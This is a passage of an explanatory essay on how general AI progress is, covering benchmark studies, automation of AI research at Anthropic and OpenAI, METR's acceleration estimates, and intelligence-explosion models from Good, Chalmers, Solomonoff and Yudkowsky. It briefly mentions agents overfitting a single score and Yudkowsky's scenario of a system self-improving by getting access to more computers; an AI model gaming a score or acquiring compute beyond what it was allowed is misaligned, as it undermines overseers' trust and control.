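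Even if the same models tend to score well across many tests, the tasks that are easy for them may not be the ones that are easy for people. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a general factor. They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on patients. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already known to be empty. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it saw the boxes only as a picture, and 0.99 when the same information also came as text. People did about equally well either way, although they found the test harder without a record of their moves, which the models always had.

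The most important question about the general factor is what developers have to do to raise it. Epoch AI describes two possibilities that would produce about the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all.

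The small second component separates models that are good at using a computer for tasks with many steps from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were at one end and OpenAI's were at the other. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not become equally exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI says this slightly favours the contingent world, but it is a weak result about a few models from 2024 and 2025. Training a model on one task and testing it on others gives more direct evidence.

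### Whether training on mathematics helps elsewhere

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) first tested more than 20 models that other developers had trained to reason. Most were good at mathematics, but many had improved little in other areas or had become worse at them. Because the models differed in size, data and design, Huan and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment to find the cause.

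They took one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which has 14 billion parameters and had learned mainly to continue text. They trained copies of it on about 47,000 mathematics problems in different ways:

- *Supervised fine-tuning* teaches by imitation. A larger model wrote out solutions, the researchers kept those with correct answers, and the copy learned to reproduce them word by word.
- *Reinforcement learning* rewards results. The copy wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was correct.

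This training included no problems from any other subject for either copy. The table gives percentage scores on some of the tests. The imitation column is for the copy that learned from long, step-by-step solutions.

| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
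| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

Both methods taught mathematics well, but imitation made the model much worse at other tasks. One test question asked for a resignation email. Before writing it, the imitation-trained copy filled its reasoning with words suited to a hard math problem, such as "wait" and "alternatively". The reinforcement-trained copy changed far fewer of its word choices. Huan and colleagues also found that imitation changed the networks' internal representations more than reinforcement did.

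The transfer index divides the average proportional gain outside mathematics by the average proportional gain in mathematics. For tasks that need little reasoning, it was −41% after imitation and +29% after reinforcement. The +29% makes the improvement look larger than it was. Nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the conversation test, where the original model scored only 10%, so a modest gain in points was a large proportional gain. The gain in following instructions was less than one point.

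Both methods increased the planning scores about sixfold, although no training problem involved planning. The original model had little practice at answering questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give a clear answer in the expected form, a skill that helps on any test, rather than from a transfer of mathematical reasoning.

Later experiments mostly support the advantage of reinforcement. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a small model trained to find examples that disprove false mathematical claims. The model also improved on four ordinary mathematics tests during reinforcement, but not during the earlier imitation stage. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that a model trained by reinforcement on mathematics kept a more even mix of skills but made limited gains outside mathematics.

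Training on other tasks can also improve a model's mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) further trained a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles alone. The share of very hard mathematics problems it could solve in at least one of several attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The model had learned its mathematics earlier, so the puzzles probably taught it to use that knowledge in longer chains of calculation and checking.

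But transfer is uneven, and results differ on where it is strongest. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whether it trained on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles. Its logic and puzzle scores hardly changed unless it trained on those subjects. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which compares statistically guaranteed performance, mathematics was instead the hardest subject to improve by training on other subjects. It was also the best source of transfer, while training on database queries slightly worsened the guarantee for mathematics. The 4-billion-parameter model's large gains may partly reflect how little it had practised answering questions, as with Huan and colleagues' planning scores.

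One reason for the unevenness may be that training transfers better between problems that share a method than between problems that share a subject. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compares training on problems from the same branch of mathematics with training on problems that need the same kind of reasoning. Training on similar reasoning helped more in all 40 comparisons, even though those problems looked less like the test problems. This is encouraging for generality, since different activities often share ways of reasoning, but it also suggests that training on one activity will help less with another that requires different reasoning.

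Writing and conversation are a harder case because no program can check whether a letter is good, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict which answers people will prefer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and coding almost as much as training on mathematics did. Rewards for checkable answers, by contrast, stopped improving open-ended tasks fairly soon, whatever requests the model trained on. The doubt about Sutton's examples, that they all come from tasks with a clear score, therefore applies to some of this training too.

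All these experiments used small models, and training may transfer better or worse in the largest ones. The results still rule out the extreme versions of Epoch AI's two worlds. Training on puzzles improved mathematics scores, so abilities cannot be completely separate. They also cannot all depend on one ability, because mathematics scores rose by 20 points while logic scores did not change.

### Games without instructions

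A high score on a familiar type of test may depend on practice, so Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded, builds tests on this principle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the latest one, which uses small turn-based games instead of static puzzles.

The player gets no instructions and is not told what counts as winning. Suppose a screen shows a grid with a blue square, some grey walls and a row of coloured marks. The player presses a button and the blue square moves. Later the square touches a mark and a wall changes colour. The player has to work out from events like these what the buttons do, what the marks mean and what the goal is, and then plan a way to reach it. This invented game is simpler than many real ones, but it requires the same abilities.

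The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so pressing buttons at random until something works earns very little. ARC Prize considers this a comparison of learning efficiency (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). People can solve all of the games.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best score by a model was 0.50%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the revised version of ARC Prize's paper. ARC Prize's July 2026 page on Claude Opus 5 lists a score of 30.16% for that model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Treating the March score as evidence of a lasting obstacle would have repeated Dreyfus's mistake about chess.

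On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9%. The scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model, sends back its moves and manages the record of what has happened. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for comparisons because it works the same way for every company's models. The Provider Adapter harness let the model use OpenAI's features for managing its *context*, the text and images the model can consult at any moment. A game can produce a long history, and a model that loses track of earlier discoveries has to make them again.

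The Standard figure is better for comparing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Opus 5. The higher figure is a better guide to what the whole system can do if OpenAI's features work equally well on other long tasks, and people use notes too. But the same model produced both scores, so the difference between 62.7% and 99.9% is not an improvement over time.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test. ARC Prize said it was not claiming the model is AGI, which follows from its definition of AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test exploration, modelling, planning and finding a goal, but leave out most human skills. ARC Prize designs each version to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people, and expects to need new versions as AI improves. A perfect score would close the gap this version measures, but people could still find others.

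The format of the games was also more familiar by September. ARC Prize kept the test games from the public, but developers had known the format for months and could have trained models on similar games. The March score came closer to measuring how models deal with a new kind of task, while the September score measures how they deal with new examples of a kind their developers knew about. Dealing with new examples is still harder than repeating memorized answers, and the change in score over six months is very large.

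Another weakness appears when a system has to improve from one game to the next. Epoch AI had models play a complicated board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, repeatedly, and *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that they learned from experience. Working out a game during one session and getting better at it over many are different abilities, and a person normally has both. GPT-6 Astra came out after the report, so the result may have changed.

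### From examinations to paid work

Most benchmarks resemble exams, with short questions that contain the necessary information and have a known answer. Two projects from autumn 2025 instead tested models on work that people are paid to do, and their results differed sharply.

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, tests models on tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. A task might be to write a legal memo, make an engineering drawing or prepare a care plan, and it comes with the relevant files. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without being told which was which.

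The best model in the original test, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under 48% of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for its GPT-5.4. OpenAI designed the test and sells the model, but outsiders can examine 220 of the tasks.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 240 complete projects that freelancers had already been paid to do. The projects included architecture, animation, video games and data analysis, and took a person about 29 hours on average. Each AI system got the client's brief and files and had to produce everything the client would receive. Human evaluators compared the result with the freelancer's work and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

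In October 2025 the best system, an agent called Manus, produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. Some of the other attempts had damaged or missing files, and many were not good enough for a professional to hand over. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this figure does not show what current ones can do.

The two tests disagree partly because their grading standards differ. GDPval gives a model credit when graders prefer its document to an expert's, even if both have faults, whereas one serious fault can make a whole project worthless in the Remote Labor Index. The Index's freelance projects are also longer and more often involve images, sound and three-dimensional models, which is consistent with the trouble that models had with pictures in Haznitrama and colleagues' work.

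Length matters more than it might seem. Suppose a project has 30 parts, all of them necessary, and a system gets each part right independently with probability *p*. It completes the project with probability *p*^30:

| Success on each part | Success on the whole project |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |

A system that gets nine parts in ten right would do well in an examination but would fail almost every client who needs all the parts of a long project to be right. This is only a rough guide, because real systems can notice and correct some of their mistakes. But it shows why a system with a low score on whole projects may still have most of the necessary skills, and why its score could rise suddenly after a fairly small gain in reliability.

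### How general the progress is

The common rise in scores is good evidence that recent progress has been broad, at least for work that a computer can present as text, but it is weak evidence about the cause. The training experiments show that some of the breadth comes from skills transferring between tasks, especially tasks that share a way of reasoning, but the gains shrink or disappear elsewhere. ARC-AGI-3 provides the strongest evidence of generality because the player has to discover the task as well as perform it, although the developers knew what kind of test was coming.

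These results fit a picture in which developers train models for many abilities separately and get some others as a result. Step 1 of Good's argument remains plausible, since a machine could come to surpass people at every activity even if its developers had to train it for each one. Training this way would cost more than a general method that improved everything together, and progress would depend on developers continuing to find suitable training tasks and the money to use them. Machines would probably be late to master activities with slow or unclear feedback.

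## Machine design as the activity that matters

Machine design is the only activity in Good's definition that matters for starting an intelligence explosion. Good infers the machine's skill at design from its superiority at every intellectual activity, but a system that wrote bad novels and gave bad legal advice could start an explosion just as well if it was good enough at designing AI systems.

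This makes step 1 of the argument much easier to satisfy, because it only has to claim that people can build a machine that does AI research better than they do. Good's version in the IBM lecture is close to this. The machine may not even have to be better than people. Chan and colleagues point out that only thousands of people work on the most capable AI systems. Developers can copy software, so with enough compute, a system no better than an ordinary researcher could add the equivalent of millions more. *AI research automation*, meaning AI systems designing, training and testing AI systems, could therefore start an explosion before any machine was ultraintelligent.

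A designer can build a machine with skills the designer lacks. None of the people who built AlphaGo could have beaten Lee Sedol at Go, but they knew how to make a program learn, and they could use the results of its games to check whether it had learned. A machine could likewise design systems that surpass it, provided it could tell good results from bad ones.

### Whether AI research is a narrow activity

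AI research may demand more breadth than that. Deciding what the next model should be able to do requires thinking about what customers want, what other scientists have found and what could go wrong. Interpreting a test result can require suspecting, sometimes from experience with a quite different problem, that the model got its answers through a shortcut. To build a system that gives good medical advice, a designer has to recognize good medical advice or find someone who can. If research needs judgement this broad, requiring a machine to be skilled at all of AI research is only slightly less demanding than requiring it to be skilled at everything.

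Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own work, replies that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers enlarge something, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and the account says Claude is now very good at that kind of work. This is a fair description of much recent progress, although it comes from the company that sells Claude. It also assumes that somebody chose well what to enlarge. A bad choice wastes an afternoon in a small experiment, but it could waste months of compute in a large training run.

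The experiments on transfer between tasks suggest an intermediate answer. A system trained for AI research would probably become good at other technical work that uses similar reasoning. Choosing research problems may be the last part of AI research that machines master, because feedback on those choices is very slow. The first automated researcher may resemble Quill, the hypothetical system that writes superhuman software and forgets everything overnight, more than it resembles a chess program or Good's machine.

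### The stages of an experiment

Suppose a researcher wonders whether a language model learns more if it reads easy texts before hard ones. Her project has five stages:

1. *Choosing the question.* She decides that this idea deserves two weeks and that the other forty on her list can wait.
2. *Designing the experiment.* She will train two models on the same texts, one in order of difficulty and one in random order.
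3. *Writing the code.* She needs a program that sorts the texts and trains both models.
4. *Running and debugging.* One of the runs stops overnight with an error she has never seen.
5. *Judging the results.* The model that read easy texts first scores half a point higher. She has to decide whether this is luck, and whether it would still hold for a model a thousand times larger.

Automation has gone furthest in writing code. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This share, measured in lines, is a conservative estimate of how much of the typing Claude did instead of people, because the software fails to credit Claude for some lines and the remainder includes lines that other programs generated automatically. But it is a weak measure of who did the thinking, because Claude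 is credited with every line of a change even when an engineer did a good part of the job by specifying it exactly and rejecting two drafts.

Many, but not all, of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

Anthropic tests how well each new model runs experiments toward a fixed goal. Claude receives a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible without failing its correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These multiples depend heavily on how inefficient the original program was, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speed-ups in real training. The comparison between models is more informative, because the task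 stayed the same. The task is also ideal for a machine, because speed can be measured automatically.

Debugging has no such score, but the evidence is still fairly good. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the computers and very little explanation. Claude tried one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging option that was causing the crashes. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and that one team has stopped holding its help sessions. I trust this sort of evidence more than an enthusiastic anecdote because people don't ask fewer questions to make a model look good.

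Designing experiments is harder to automate, and Anthropic's best evidence comes from a single project. In April 2026 it gave a group of agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they closed between the weak model's score on its own and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and a system that can make repeated attempts against one score may find methods that work for little else. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

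To test judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step, and another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, decided whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, though. On another 127 moments when the researcher's step was already strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If a share *w* of a researcher's steps are weak ones, Mythos Preview would have the better idea in

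0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*)

of all cases. This reaches one half only when *w* is about 68%, so Claude would be the better guide overall only for a researcher who went wrong two times in three.

People still choose the research questions. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of research work, very little of it was high-level planning, though every category had grown since January.

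### What "leads" and "intern" mean

Anthropic combines all these stages in one number, its R&D Automation Index. In August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the index works. The index uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. Claude leads a task at AL4, where it does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories, some inside others. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude assigned the level.

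Nothing reached AL5. More than 90% of the work was at the level of collaboration or above, so the rise from 1% to 26% came largely from tasks moving from collaborating to leading. A modest gain in reliability can move many tasks across that line within a few months. The raters are Anthropic's own models, which may rate Claude too highly or misjudge how much a supervisor contributes. For these reasons, the direction of the change is more believable than its exact size.

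OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but it sets no success rate. Over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. A human intern would need some help too, but this is far from a system that can work alone for days.

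By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were also doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. An agent that fails for eight hours still adds a full workday to the agents' total, so eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly treats the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

### Tests from outside

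METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. In March 2024 Claude Opus 3 had a time horizon of about four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours.

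METR put Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, at "at least" 16 hours, and considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To measure this horizon, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* counts 31 tasks of eight hours or more, most of them in software engineering, where success is easy to check. If a model completes nearly all of them, the curve passes 50% beyond the data, and a few lucky or unlucky attempts can change the estimate a lot. The horizon for 80% success is much shorter and is a better guide to what people can delegate without checking.

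METR has also run experiments that randomly assigned whether software developers could use AI on each task. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them faster. In later results, published in February (METR 2026), developers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no gain. The real benefit could be much larger, because some developers and tasks with a lot to gain never entered the experiment. These were open-source programmers using the tools of 2025, so the figures do not describe AI companies today. But they show that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, which matters because much of the evidence from inside the companies is what staff believe.

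The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's models have made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks. OpenAI reports that its agents' success rate on the tasks researchers gave them rose between January and July. Both could be right, because researchers learn which tasks an agent can handle and stop giving it the others, so the success rate can rise even if the agent does not improve.

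### Why most of the work is not enough

Suppose a project takes 100 hours. AI makes 80 of those hours instantaneous and leaves the other 20 as they were. The project now takes 20 hours, so it goes five times as fast. No further improvement in the automated part can help, because that part already takes no time. In computing this is called *Amdahl's law*. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

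1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With *p* at 80% and *s* at 10, the answer is only about 3.6. The limits for instantaneous work are:

| Share of the work that becomes instantaneous | Total speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of work that is automated from 80% to 90% doubles the speed, and so would raising it from 98% to 99%. Automation can therefore have disappointing effects for a long time and very large ones near the end. Some of the remaining hours are spent waiting for training runs to finish, and better judgement does not directly shorten that wait.

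Partial help can also speed up research. Taken at face value, Anthropic's index shows that Claude leads 26% of the work and shares another 64% with people. If the work it leads became instantaneous, the shared work went twice as fast, and the remaining 10% did not change, a 100-hour project would take 0 + 32 + 10 = 42 hours, making it about 2.4 times as fast. The shared work would account for 32 of the 58 hours saved. METR (2026) made a related criticism of Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought had overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before full automation.

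Anthropic has already met one of these bottlenecks. Its engineers merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and reviewing that code became a new constraint. The company now uses Claude to review code too. It found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put an eightfold increase in code into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He adds that some of his colleagues disagree. A reader's comment on Kwa's note gives one reason for doubt. Suppose every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If coding was half the job, useful output could only double, even if writing code took no time. Researchers could produce 8 times the code only if coding had taken up at least seven-eighths of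 the job.

A more likely explanation is that some of the extra code goes into work nobody would have done before. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the fixes were probably worth much less than four years of an engineer's time.

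### The pace since October 2025

All these measures describe parts of the research process, but the explosion depends on whether the models themselves improve faster. The best evidence on that is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed its employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though they did not rule out 1.3 or 3 times.

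Anthropic's staff give much higher figures for their own work.

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 12 times | Staff members' estimates of their productivity with the best internal model and without AI, October 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 and in 2024 |
| About 4 times | The median estimate by 130 research staff of their output with Mythos Preview and without AI, March 2026 |
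| 1.9 times | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 and before |

*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the estimate of a 12-fold speedup comes from informal Slack polls. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's speedup is not the company's. Even if every answer were accurate, Amdahl's law would produce a gap between individual and company speedups, since a researcher who does her own tasks 12 times as fast still waits for compute and for other people's decisions.

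The figure of 1.9 comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of its pace. The two findings are close, because 1.9 is just short of a doubling and the interval extends well above and below 2. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7, and that METR's number is higher because it includes models Anthropic has not released.

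The estimate depends on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), from a small news site, reports that METR's alternative analyses ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

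Faster progress can also have causes other than the automation of AI research. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people invented. A month later, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos Preview. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, and it attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

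Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, took out a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), writing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up research at the company but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

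METR's two rounded figures allow a rough check against the worked example. If Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, the company would make 1.2 units without AI. AI then makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast, the same speedup as making 40% of the work instantaneous and leaving the rest unchanged. That 40% is far less than the share of code that Claude writes, which is 80%. METR also found that people still use the models mainly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

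## When repeated improvement speeds up and when it fades

In an intelligence explosion, each round of improvement would produce better models that speed up the next round, and this would continue for many rounds. A company that starts improving its models twice as fast has sped up only once. Steps 3 and 4 of Good's argument do not guarantee an explosion, because a machine that can design a better machine might design one that is only slightly better, or take a very long time to do it.

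Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains showed that every machine can design a better one while the total stays below a limit. The simplest case has gains of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which after *n* machines add up to

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(*n*−1) = 2 − 1/2^(*n*−1).

The total never passes 2, however many machines there are.

Even if each gain is smaller than the last, the total can grow without limit. If the gains are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it takes 31 machines for the total to pass 4 and 12,367 for it to pass 10. At one machine a year, that would be too slow to call an explosion. To get from step 3 to step 4, Good needed to know how fast the gains shrink, if they do, and how long each one takes.

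### A series of machines

Chalmers reconstructed Good's argument to show which assumptions it depends on. Using his terms AI (at least average human intelligence), AI+ (beyond the most intelligent human) and AI++ (superintelligence), and leaving out the phrase "absent defeaters", the premises are:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

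It follows that there will be AI++. "Before long" means within centuries. One of his arguments for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed enormous luck. The second premise assumes that AI will be built by extendible methods, which developers can easily improve once they have worked.

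The explosion comes from the third premise, which depends on the proportionality thesis that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its creator, it can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. Since 1.1^49 is about 107, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. Chalmers points out that the thesis therefore only has to hold until the machines are superintelligent, which makes it easier to defend, although 49 successful generations in a row is still a lot to assume.

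He defends the proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. He thinks the difference in their design ability was fairly small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. This is good evidence that a small increase in ability can greatly improve what someone designs, but weaker evidence that the next increase will help as much, because the remaining problems may be harder than Turing's. None of the published commentaries on the paper concentrated on the thesis, which mildly disappointed him.

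Even if the thesis is true, growth may be slow. If each generation takes a year and improves on the last by 10%, a hundredfold increase would take 49 years. Faster growth requires the separate assumption that the machines will run on much faster hardware than brains.

Whether the thesis is true also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Suppose five machines in a row score 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on some test, so that each scores 100% more than the last. If another researcher reports the base-2 logarithms of those scores, which are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the gains shrink from 100% to 50%, 33% and 25%, although the machines are the same. Chalmers acknowledges the problem and restricts his argument to scales that fit our intuitive judgements of intelligence. But intuition is not much help in deciding whether one machine is twice as intelligent as another. Quantities with natural units, such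 as the amount of compute a system needs for a fixed job, are easier to measure.

He also gives a version of the argument that does not mention intelligence. It requires an ability that, as it increases, brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more of it. Programming is a plausible candidate. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, programming ability should explode. Other abilities would follow only if they are related to programming. A machine might become a brilliant programmer without getting better at making peace, though it might then be able to design another machine that was good at it. Tests of current models show that training in one skill does not always improve others, so this version is more realistic than one that relies on a single scale of intelligence.

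### Infinity in eleven years

The American researcher Ray Solomonoff, who worked on how machines can learn general rules from data, had already added a time scale to the argument. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, began by observing that the price of computing was halving about every four years. He credited this to a community of at most several thousand creative scientists and engineers, and asked what would happen once machines joined it.

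In his model, *c* is the size of the community, including machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both are 1 at the start. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial scientists, in units such that *R* = 1 would buy the equivalent of the whole human community every year at the starting price. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *a* *c*.

The community grows faster when computing is cheaper, and computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Setting *a* to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, makes the price halve every four years for as long as *c* stays at 1. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives *R*(*x* − 1) = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2, and putting this back into the first equation gives

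d*c*/d*t* = *a*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

Something that grows in proportion to the square of its size becomes infinite at a definite date, whereas something that grows in proportion to its size grows exponentially and always stays finite. Here, reaching infinity takes about four and a half years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1, and 21 years if it is 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

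Solomonoff chose 0.1 for his forecast. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines would cost $100 billion. If prices kept halving, the machines would cost $100 million forty years later, and a budget of $10 million a year would buy a tenth of them each year. In the model, the community then takes about five years to double and ten years to grow tenfold. It reaches a hundred times its original size one year later and becomes infinite about six weeks after that.

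He did not believe the infinity would occur, warning that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. That estimate is less cautious than it sounds, because the hundredfold point is so close to the infinity that the equations may already have broken down.

In this model, machines become cheaper and therefore more numerous, but not more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a "population explosion". The model also assumes that research never gets harder, since a community of fixed size would keep halving the price of computing forever. The historical trend did not come from such a community. Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that Intel, for example, put exponentially more researcher-hours and money into successive generations of chips.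 But he adds that the power of the chips doubled faster than the investment did, so allowing for harder research would weaken the acceleration but not necessarily remove it.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky's central question is how much extra thinking ability a machine gains by using its thinking to improve itself. He illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, though he doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium. A reactor's multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. In Chicago the factor was 1.0006. The reaction doubled every two minutes, and the physicists shut it down after 28 minutes.

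The reaction grew so slowly because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If the other neutrons alone had produced a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends as much on the delay before the return as on its size.

Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In a "fizzle", each further improvement takes exponentially more work. If 1,000 units of work produce log₁₀(1,000) = 3 units of improvement, reinvesting those 3 units raises the total only to log₁₀(1,003) ≈ 3.0013, and another round adds almost nothing. In a "combustion", AI systems join a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually as AI labour gets cheaper. In an "explosion", one system improves quickly by rewriting its software or getting access to more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

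Past examples point in different directions. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only steady gains in rating, so improvement there seems to fade. But evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that brains can keep improving without exponentially more effort, though natural selection works so differently from engineers that it is weak evidence of how soon engineers would run out of good ideas. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified". He argues that no single growth law covers all these cases, and that people should model the causes of growth instead of choosing a curve they like.

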